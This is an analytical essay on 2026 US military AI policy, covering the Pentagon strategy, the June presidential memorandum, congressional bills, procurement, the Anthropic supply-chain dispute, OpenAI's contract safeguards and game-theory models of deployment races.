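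Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that the strategy would eliminate. That goes further than the strategy's text, which lists the blockers in one section and redefines responsible AI in another. Hegseth did not formally repeal the 2020 principles or the 2021 tenets, but he told the AI office to align all existing AI policy with the strategy. GAO was still auditing the Pentagon against the tenets that autumn.

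### Safety language returns in June

Top-level American policy lacked the promise of safety for about five months, until Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and ordered agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But he also promised to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI, a phrase Sullivan could have used, and said that AI could make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians.

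The memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, AI systems must be:

- reliable, performing as required without failure under given conditions;
- robust, keeping up a level of performance even outside the intended conditions;
- steerable, so that people can shape the system's behaviour towards given objectives;
- controllable, so that people can monitor the system and correct it.

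These definitions are more useful to an engineer than the five principles of 2020, and robustness would address the missile-spotting program's failure on images taken from an unfamiliar angle. Trump gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods and asked for plans for an AI test range. Another clause requires that no company be able to disable or materially alter a system without the government's approval. That clause grew out of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's models.

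Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, described a "decisive shift" from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid "lip service" to constitutional rights.

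Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, contains separate assessments by two former officials who took the memo more seriously. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, looked past the rhetoric and found "more continuity than change". Trump had kept commanders accountable for how they use AI, as Biden had, and a revision of the autonomous weapons directive was already expected. But Horowitz questioned whether this White House would do what it said.

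Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argued that the administration was treating speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". In Nguyen's reading, the government depends on AI that it did not build and cannot replicate, so it wants both quick access to the technology and its own means of checking it. Under Biden, voluntary testing of the most advanced models went through a civilian standards body. Trump's memorandum brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a contract term.

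Nguyen describes the June memorandum accurately, but the January strategy is still in force and its wording supports the opposite approach. Officials can cite the memorandum to delay a system for more tests, or go to the Barrier Removal Board to have the tests waived. The proposed cut to the testing office makes me doubt that those seeking a delay would usually win. In GAO's survey, three people did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems, so the Pentagon was some way from meeting the June standard of controllability.

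If Horowitz is right that policy changed less than rhetoric, the early months of 2026 come closer to an experiment on whether safety language alone speeds deployment, because many of the underlying rules were still in place. The experiment would be short and messy, though.

### The autonomous weapons directive

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons. The directive makes senior officials responsible for overseeing the development, purchase, testing and fielding of autonomous weapons, with some exceptions. It also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase the Pentagon has never clearly defined. The Biden administration last revised the directive in 2023.

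The deadline was 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive since then, so the 2023 version is presumably still in force. The delay could mean that officials are being careful, that they disagree, or that they are busy.

An update would not necessarily weaken the rules. Horowitz thought it could make an obscure document easier for the public to understand, and technology has changed a lot since 2023. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, worried about the haste. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and by software that recommends targets. He warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger an accident in a hastily fielded system, and that a host country might respond by withdrawing American rights to bases or airspace. A waiver board in Washington could not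 overturn that decision.

### Did deployment speed up?

The clearest growth in the months after the January strategy was in office software. The Pentagon's technology chief said that GenAI.mil, a service that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models such as Google's Gemini, grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026 (*Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, 2026). The June figure is more than 40 per cent of the department's workforce of about 3.5 million.

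The figure overstates what the strategy achieved. GenAI.mil launched only in December 2025, and a popular new service grows quickly from a small base whatever its owners say about safety. Staff have used such tools to write performance reviews and award citations. Errors in these documents are unlikely to kill anyone, so this growth shows little about how fast armed forces would adopt targeting software.

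AI use was already rising quickly before the change. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), federal agencies reported more than doubling their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, when Biden's officials were still promising responsible speed. That count covers the whole government, not just the armed forces, but it does mean that fast growth in 2026 could be a continuation of the earlier trend.

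The most visible step on autonomous weapons is a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the twelfth of the combatant commands that direct American forces, and it is meant to gather the services' scattered drone work under one four-star officer. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The planners said its mission was to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. Their case rests on cost and mass, and safety plays no visible part in it.

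Creating the command requires legislation, and the planners have until the end of December to discuss its powers with lawmakers (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If no legislation comes, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. The plan shows ambition, but it isn't evidence of faster deployment until the command is working.

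Safety language is not necessary for fast deployment, at least in the United States. In January the Pentagon stopped promising safety, and over the following months it signed up more than a million AI users and began planning a command for autonomous weapons. If officials had needed the promise to win consent, some of these efforts should have stalled.

This does not prove that the promise never helped. Hicks had tried to persuade the objectors, but Hegseth bypassed them by giving a board the power to waive their requirements. A government that can't overrule its objectors so easily, because it governs in coalition or depends on allied approval, might still need to persuade them.

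Better evidence would be a list of the weapons reviewed under Directive 3000.09, with the dates each review began and ended. If reviews became shorter after January 2026, the new policy might be the reason, though less so if they had already been getting shorter under Biden. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

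### Resistance in Congress

The policy change also met resistance in the Senate, where members introduced several bills on military AI within a few weeks around the start of June 2026. Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly also made proposals. On 8 June, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats on defence, introduced a bill on autonomous weapons. Two days later, it became the basis for the Senate Armed Services Committee's rules on those weapons.

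Besides the fail-safes and testing the committee wanted, its draft would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, the Arms Control Association reports. That would protect the review from the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive only requirements that are not in statute. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would require the testing office to check that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts, while the Pentagon is requesting a budget for that office that is a third of its former size.

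The Republican-controlled committee accepted the Democrats' text into the main bill, so the measure had support beyond the Democrats. Vice President JD Vance spoke about the need for safeguards on autonomous weapons shortly before Trump signed the June memorandum, according to *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

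These events also suggest that promises of safety had been limiting opposition. A senator could leave the details to the Pentagon while officials promised to police themselves, but had a reason to put testing rules into law once Hegseth described them as blockers. If this is right, safety language does lower political barriers, as critics suspect, and dropping it raises them again.

The dates only partly support this reading. Gillibrand introduced her bill on 2 June, three days before the presidential memorandum, so the memorandum cannot have provoked it, though the January strategy might have. Some of the resistance predates both documents. Members of both parties sought the ban on AI nuclear launches in 2023, and the committee asked for GAO's audit in 2024, when the Pentagon was repeatedly promising responsible AI. Lawmakers wanted checks despite these promises, though they seem to have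 wanted them more urgently in 2026.

Congress also wanted more autonomous weapons sooner, with legal conditions attached. The armed services committee's draft recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems more than three months before Hegseth announced his own. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained of the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology, and it added money for drones. Such conditions could slow individual projects while making the whole programme easier to defend.

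### Other things that changed

Other causes could have produced both the faster adoption and the resistance. AI models were improving quickly, and Hegseth cited their progress as a reason to hurry. A better model attracts users even if policy stays the same, and it may frighten legislators who had ignored a weaker one.

War gives commanders an urgent reason to field whatever helps, but it also gives members of Congress who oppose the war a reason to question the weapons used in it. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) describes how the committee approved its own defence bill in June after heated debates about the war with Iran. The Senate's appropriators cited American military operations in 2026 when they complained about low munitions stocks and slow purchasing.

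Rivalry with China is a weaker explanation for the change, because it was just as prominent before the change. Biden and Flournoy both gave it as a reason to move quickly. The rivalry may explain why two administrations with very different views of safeguards both wanted more AI, and why Congress kept funding it.

The change of administration is the hardest factor to separate out, because Hegseth's strategy came with it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that relations between Congress and the Pentagon had been poor for a year, with public disagreements on many subjects besides AI. Some senators may have written rules for autonomous weapons because they distrusted Hegseth, and might have done so even if he had said the same things as Hicks.

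If the missing words had been the main grievance, their return should have calmed critics in the weeks after 5 June. Instead, Gallego criticized the passage about eliminating barriers, and EPIC dismissed the assurances about rights. This is weak evidence, because a few weeks is too short to judge and bills already in preparation would have gone ahead anyway. But the reaction fits Horowitz's view that language about accountability "lands differently" when people doubt that the government will respect limits on its power. A promise of safety can reduce political opposition only if opponents believe it, and the January strategy had given them reasons not to.

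## Safety claims in contracts and sales

A ministry's principles affect a particular system only when somebody buys it. The buyer must decide what to ask for, whose evidence to believe and what to put in the contract. A safety claim can speed up or delay the purchase at each step.

### From requirement to fielding

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) divide a typical military purchase into six phases, from working out what the forces need to reviewing what they got. When the purchase is an AI system, the phases often overlap and repeat because suppliers keep changing the software.

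Suppose an army wants software that picks out possible targets in drone video. A safety claim passes through the purchase roughly like this:

1. The army writes a requirement. Any supplier can claim to be "reliable", but a tester can check "no more than two false identifications in a hundred, at night and in rain".
2. Suppliers offer assurance, which is evidence that the product meets the requirement. It might include their own test results or a list of uses that the software will refuse.
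3. Security officials accredit the supplier and the software. They check whether the company can handle secrets and whether the system protects its data.
4. Testers try the software in conditions like those it will meet in service.
5. Lawyers settle the contract, which fixes what the supplier must prove, which uses are off limits and who answers for failures.
6. The army fields the software, trains the users and, ideally, keeps measuring the error rate.

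Safety claims can save the most time during assurance, accreditation and testing. An army that trusts a supplier's results can skip some of its own tests, and an office doesn't have to repeat accreditation if a product already has it. Writing a safeguard into the requirement or the contract usually adds time at first, because people have to agree on it, but it may prevent a longer argument later.

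Accreditation can be a demanding check, but it tests security rather than accuracy. Software that protects its data perfectly can still mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher. A buyer can easily misread accreditation as proof of general safety, and the software then enters service sooner without anyone knowing how it affects civilians.

Goussac and Boulanin want safeguards written into the requirement and the contract, because adding them to a finished product is expensive. They recommend that ministries publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols. The buyer also needs enough in-house expertise to test suppliers' claims.

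They expect published standards to make purchases faster as well as safer, since companies could design for a known target and officials would request fewer missing documents. Hicks and Sullivan made a similar promise, but this one is easier to check. If a ministry publishes an error rate and its purchases then get faster, outsiders can see whether the products met that rate.

Most of the pressure now is to shorten the purchasing process. Traditional purchasing suits large hardware. The US Air Force, for example, conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. An AI model would be obsolete many times over in that period. According to Goussac and Boulanin, governments are responding by working more closely with suppliers, buying in small, repeated steps and trying new ways to get assurance.

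Each change could strengthen a safeguard or remove it. Working closely with a supplier helps an army understand the product, but it can also leave the army dependent on the seller's account of it. If someone must approve each step, buying in small steps gives officials more chances to stop. Without that requirement, an army could test only the first version and use the fifth in war. Goussac and Boulanin warn that if governments think they must choose between speed and their legal commitments, they may cut the procedures that carry out those commitments.

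They used policy documents, interviews with officials and a closed workshop, but found it difficult to establish how governments apply their responsible AI commitments in these faster purchases. Their study therefore identifies where safeguards could be left out, but not how often this happens.

### Anthropic's two limits

A lawsuit has revealed one such purchase in unusual detail. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

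The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. In June 2025 Claude received the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified material, including sensitive material. In July the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon accredited Claude with both limits in place and did not treat them as a security problem.

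The two limits were purely contractual and protected people only as far as the Pentagon chose to respect them. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy extended that demand to every AI supplier. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written to address the surveillance AI had made possible. Testing could in principle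 settle the question of reliability, but the dispute over surveillance is about what the law should forbid.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

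Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March.

The law that Hegseth cited defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic is the only American company to have received the label, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

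The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He later added that the company had suggested officers phone it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. A commander could reasonably reject that arrangement as unworkable. That is a reason to negotiate or choose another supplier, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would commit sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

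### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, which violates the First Amendment's protection of speech.

Lin also found that the government's security case had failed. Anthropic cannot access or change a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings cannot be readily inspected. Officials' only remaining argument was that they could not trust the company. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was still free to buy its AI from another supplier.

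The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, dealt with the other statute, a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war.

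On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support" for finding that the continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

At a hearing in May, Katsas had said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had made much the same point about unpredictability when it refused to let Claude run lethal autonomous warfare, but the judges treated it as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the supplier. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any maker of large AI models.

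Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) said on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's injunction is also pending, in another appeals court.

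For now, both rulings stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Lin's order bars the government from enforcing Trump's instruction to other agencies and Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company. Contractors still have reason to be nervous, and after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

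### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, agreed to supply AI for classified military work on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. In a statement defending the deal, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

The company named three red lines. The Pentagon was not to use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It cited these safeguards:

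- The models run only in the cloud, in data centres, and not on "edge" devices such as drones.
- OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack", the software that surrounds the model. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden uses, and OpenAI can update them.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved.
- The contract restricts surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, and OpenAI can end it if the government breaks the terms.
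- American law already limits what the Pentagon may do.

In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called the reported safety layer "safety theater" and described much of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon as lies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so his criticism alone is weak evidence. The contract language that OpenAI published is a stronger reason for doubt.

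The contract permits use for "all lawful purposes" but bars the AI from directing autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause is narrower than the red line because it forbids nothing where no rule requires human control. The contract also cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 and its requirement for rigorous testing, but that directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning them.

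OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so its limits would stay the same even if the directive were relaxed. The published text supports this for the directive, which it cites by date. The general phrase about law, regulation and policy has no date, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers later changes.

Critics can also question how much protection keeping the models in the cloud provides. OpenAI says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, but if the link works, a model in a data centre could send the drone instructions. The model could also rank targets for an officer to approve, which OpenAI's red lines do not clearly rule out. If a main danger is that software leads commanders to approve more strikes, OpenAI's advertised safeguards hardly address it.

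The surveillance terms changed within days. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced an added ban on deliberate tracking, including with commercially purchased personal data. It said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible, but the addition suggests the first version left room for doubt. The new ban covers intentional surveillance, but Amodei had also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

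OpenAI had a fair point against Anthropic when it said that rivals had reduced their technical guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. Lin's account of Claude's limited monitor largely supports this. If OpenAI's classifiers work, they could catch a violation that Anthropic would never have known about. But OpenAI published no error rates for them and said only that it was "confident" that the forbidden uses could not happen.

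### What the limits cost and what they sold

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of government measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it to raise concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The revenue forecasts are Anthropic's own, but the government did not rebut them. The injunction has prevented much of the damage. Some agencies kept working with the company, and in April 2026 news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

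The Pentagon said it objected to a supplier having control over military operations. By that standard, OpenAI should have worried it more than Anthropic, yet the Pentagon punished Anthropic and signed with OpenAI. OpenAI had stronger technical controls because it runs and updates the safety software around its models and keeps its own staff involved, while Anthropic had no access to a deployed model.

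The wording of the contracts may explain this. Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even if they were legal. OpenAI mostly accepted the Pentagon's view of what is lawful and added technical checks. A defence ministry can much more easily accept a safeguard that helps it follow its own rules than one that adds a rule it didn't choose.

Other factors complicate the comparison. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the punishment, so the company may have been punished more for speaking out than for its limits. A quieter company with the same limits might only have lost the contract. Trump also called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", so politics played a part too.

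OpenAI's safeguards probably did not persuade the Pentagon to buy, since the Pentagon was already trying to get rid of restrictions. They were more useful for giving uneasy employees and customers a reason to accept a military contract. Employees can be a political barrier, as Google found over Project Maven, and in March employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. It is unknown how many employees and customers the safeguards won over.

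The safeguards may also have delayed the sale. OpenAI says it held back from classified work at first because its safeguards were not ready. If so, the safeguards first slowed deployment and later helped to justify it, as one would expect of real safeguards.

In a 2025 interview study of AI firms, no interviewee called ethics an absolute deal breaker. Interviews can't show how common an attitude is across an industry, and firms that had already ruled out military work may have had little reason to take part. Answering an interviewer also carries no financial risk, whereas Anthropic risked billions of dollars the following year by refusing to give up its last two restrictions. Still, Anthropic is not a clear counterexample, because it had no objection to military work as such and had already abandoned most of its restrictions to keep the business.

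### The ethical case for a weapon that can discriminate

Weapons makers go further than OpenAI by arguing that autonomy itself is the safeguard. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the American weapons company Anduril, has asked where the "moral high ground" is in a landmine that can't tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank. Shield AI, which makes drones and the software that flies them, says its mission is to protect service members and civilians.

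Luckey's comparison is sound but limited. A mine that spares buses is better than one that doesn't, and anyone who accepts indiscriminate mines has little reason to reject more selective ones. The comparison is also a good reply to critics who object to any machine that selects its own targets, since armies have used such machines for generations.

But a safety claim does not by itself show that buying the weapon will save lives, because that depends on what the weapon replaces. Suppose that 100 blind mines would kill ten civilians and 100 discriminating mines would kill one. An army that replaces its blind mines with the same number of discriminating ones saves nine lives, though laying more mines would reduce that gain. An army that would otherwise have laid no mines, because its lawyers or voters would not accept blind ones, causes one additional civilian death.

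Luckey's slogan also compares autonomous weapons with a weak alternative. An army that buys an autonomous drone may be replacing a missile guided by a trained operator, who can already tell a bus from a tank. A fair comparison would test whether the drone does this more reliably than the operator in bad weather and against an enemy who disguises tanks.

Shield AI promises to protect both service members and civilians, but these goals can conflict. If keeping soldiers out of danger leads commanders to use force more often, civilians may be worse off overall even though each strike is safer for them. A company can protect soldiers with every system it sells and never find out whether it has protected civilians.

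### Whose standard of safety?

Khlaaf and Myers West also make a wider argument about who decides when a system is safe enough. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found formal risk analysis. Starr distinguished the size of a risk, which experts can estimate, from the level of risk people will accept. He thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with the estimate, and society sets the threshold above which somebody must act.

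Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. Engineers can design a reactor to meet that limit, and inspectors can fail one that doesn't. Khlaaf and Myers West say that nobody has agreed on such thresholds for AI, and that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own instead, which the two writers call "safety revisionism".

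In their account, this happens in three steps. Developers first invoke an arms race with China, or speculative threats to human existence, to argue that moving slowly is the greater danger. They then redefine the safety tests. In engineering, "safety" means preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings, but in AI it often means "alignment". Finally, they present success on the new tests as if it met the old standards, and armed forces adopt systems that traditional engineers would have rejected.

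OpenAI's statement partly illustrates this. It lists several layers of protection but gives no failure rate for any of them and no level of failure that would be unacceptable. A buyer who wanted such a level could look to the American military's own safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which defines thresholds for acceptable risk.

The best reply is that safety thresholds for power stations are poorly suited to war. People near a reactor can refuse it and burn coal instead, but an army under attack will use some weapon regardless, so the useful test is whether the AI does less harm than the people and weapons it replaces. On this view, holding AI to an absolute standard that no human officer could meet would lead to more deaths.

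Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard for judging AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their objection has some merit. Suppose a hundred officers each misidentify one vehicle in ten, for different reasons, and a program misidentifies one in twenty. The program is better on average, but if every copy misreads the same kind of bus, every unit that meets such a bus will make the same mistake, and an enemy who discovers the flaw can exploit it everywhere at once. This is a reason to measure how errors cluster as well as how many there are, but the comparison with people still matters because it shows a commander whether the older method would have killed more people.

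Defenders of the newer methods can also argue that traditional safety engineering needs a precise description of what a system is for. A general model that both summarises reports and ranks targets has no single purpose. Engineers need new tests for it, and some of the terms that Khlaaf and Myers West dislike come from attempts to develop those tests. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that a system with no defined purpose should not be choosing targets.

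The Anthropic dispute, a year after their account appeared, complicates it. Anthropic used the language of AI safety to refuse a military use and accepted heavy losses, so the newer notions of safety do not always favour adoption. Yet the dispute also supports their main worry. Amodei and Hegseth argued over whether a company or a ministry should decide when an AI model is safe enough to kill without supervision, and neither proposed leaving the decision to Congress.

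## Formal models and ethical arguments

Khlaaf and Myers West fear that AI companies exaggerate how safe their systems are. But even an honestly described safeguard can do net harm, because the state that deploys a weapon usually bears only part of the risk.

### A threshold model

Imagine two neighbouring states, one of which is deciding whether to deploy software that detects missile attacks and recommends a response. The software is worth 2 to that state. It also carries some risk of a disaster, such as a war started by a false alarm, which would cost each state 100. A state that cares only about itself deploys when its benefit exceeds its own expected loss, which is 100 times the probability of disaster, *p*:

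2 > 100*p*

It therefore deploys at any risk below 2 per cent. If it also counted its neighbour's expected loss, it would wait until the risk fell below 1 per cent.

| Risk of disaster | Does the state deploy? | Its net gain | Neighbour's net gain | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5% | Yes | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 0.5% | Yes | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

At a 3 per cent risk, the state would expect to lose 3 to gain 2, so it doesn't deploy. If engineers halve the risk, the state deploys and expects a net gain of 0.5, while its neighbour expects to lose 1.5. Together they are worse off by 1 than with no deployment, even though the safeguard worked as promised. The break-even formula doesn't apply here because use grew from zero.

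A bigger improvement, to 0.5 per cent, would have left the pair better off. So would any improvement made when the risk was already below 2 per cent, since the state would have deployed anyway. The harmful improvements are those that lower the risk from above 2 per cent to between 1 and 2 per cent.

This result depends on harm to others. If the disaster hurt only the deploying state, that state would still gain 0.5 at 1.5 per cent, and nobody would lose. The problem also disappears if the state must compensate its neighbour in full, because it would then count an expected loss of 3 and not deploy. No court could enforce this rule after an accidental war, though fear of retaliation might have a similar effect.

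The change is sudden because the state faces a yes-or-no choice. Suppose instead that it buys drone swarms one at a time. The first is worth 3.5 and the next three are worth 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and each swarm carries its own risk of disaster. At a risk of 3 per cent per swarm, the state buys one. At 2 per cent it buys two, and the combined risk rises to about 4 per cent. At 1 per cent it buys three, and the combined risk falls back to about 3 per cent. At 0.4 per cent it buys all four, and the combined risk is 1.6 per cent. Safety improvements still raise the combined risk at first, but by less than under the yes-or-no choice, and further improvements soon bring it back down.

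It also matters what the weapon replaces and whether its benefit harms the neighbour. If the missile-warning software replaces an older system that does the same job with a 1.8 per cent risk, deploying it at 1.5 per cent lowers each state's expected loss by 0.3. If instead the benefit is a military advantage over the neighbour, the neighbour loses another 2. The two states together are then worse off by 3, and no safeguard could make deployment a net gain for them.

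### Racing to deploy first

Only one state has a choice in that example. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that race to deploy the same risky technology. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. A round goes like this:

1. Both states see how much the other knows.
2. They choose at the same time whether to deploy. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better.
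3. The more powerful version gets the first chance to win the race, and a coin toss settles ties. More power makes both victory and disaster more likely.
4. If nobody has won or caused a disaster, each state has a fixed chance of learning more, and the race continues.

A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −*e*, where *e*, a number between 0 and 1, measures the enmity between them. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, so each would rather lose the race than suffer one. Stafford and colleagues look for pairs of strategies in which neither state could do better by changing only its own, and where several exist they pick the pair with the lowest risk of disaster.

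Why would a state deploy before it has mastered the technology? Suppose that both states are at level 2 and both plan to wait. Each has an even chance of finishing first, so each expects a payoff of −*e*/2. Now one of them considers trying the weaker version once. Let *r* be the probability that the attempt ends the race, including a small probability *d* of disaster. Ending the race spares the state that expected loss of *e*/2, but a disaster costs it 1. The attempt pays when

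*re*/2 > *d*

If *r* is 12 per cent and *d* is 1 per cent, the attempt is worthwhile once enmity exceeds about 0.17. Two fairly friendly states will therefore wait, but two more hostile ones will take the risk, even though both would be better off if neither did.

A state that has fallen behind faces a harder choice because it can build only a version it barely understands. It waits if enmity is low or that version is unlikely to work, but takes the risk if enmity is high and the version has a decent chance of working. In that case, catching up can make the state more cautious, because it can get the same performance from a design it understands better. A close race can therefore be safer than one in which enmity is high and the state that is behind has a decent chance of success.

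The most important result here is the effect of safety research, which Stafford and colleagues study by varying the risk of deploying the most powerful version of the technology available. Their example is a race with one leader, one laggard and an enmity of 0.3. When the risk is above about 20 per cent, neither state deploys unless the laggard catches up or someone masters the technology. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the leader deploys a weaker version while the laggard waits. Below about 17 per cent, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have.

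Suppose engineers cut the risk of a single deployment from 21 to 16 per cent. With the same settings, the probability of the race ending in disaster rises from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent. Even if they cut the deployment risk to 5 per cent, about the lowest value the settings allow, the race would still end in disaster about 5 per cent of the time. Stafford and colleagues prove that safety research can backfire in this way when the two states are level, provided the weaker version's performance and risk meet certain conditions. For a race between a leader and a laggard, they rely on numerical calculations.

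They also test a version in which a disaster hurts only the state that caused it, and safety research can still backfire. In the threshold model, the problem disappeared once the harm was private. It remains here because a state that deploys early in a race harms its rival by defeating it, even though a disaster would not.

Both states in this race know the true risks, so a certificate that didn't reduce those risks would have no effect on what they do. The model explains how real safety could hasten deployment, but it has no parliaments, lawyers or voters, so it can't show whether the promise of safety wins over objectors.

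Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing small safety advances until they have larger ones, or concentrate on making a less powerful version safer. This advice is hard to follow because the figures of 17 and 20 per cent come from invented settings, and nobody has measured such thresholds for a real weapon. If the state was going to deploy the weapon anyway, withholding a fix only leaves it more dangerous.

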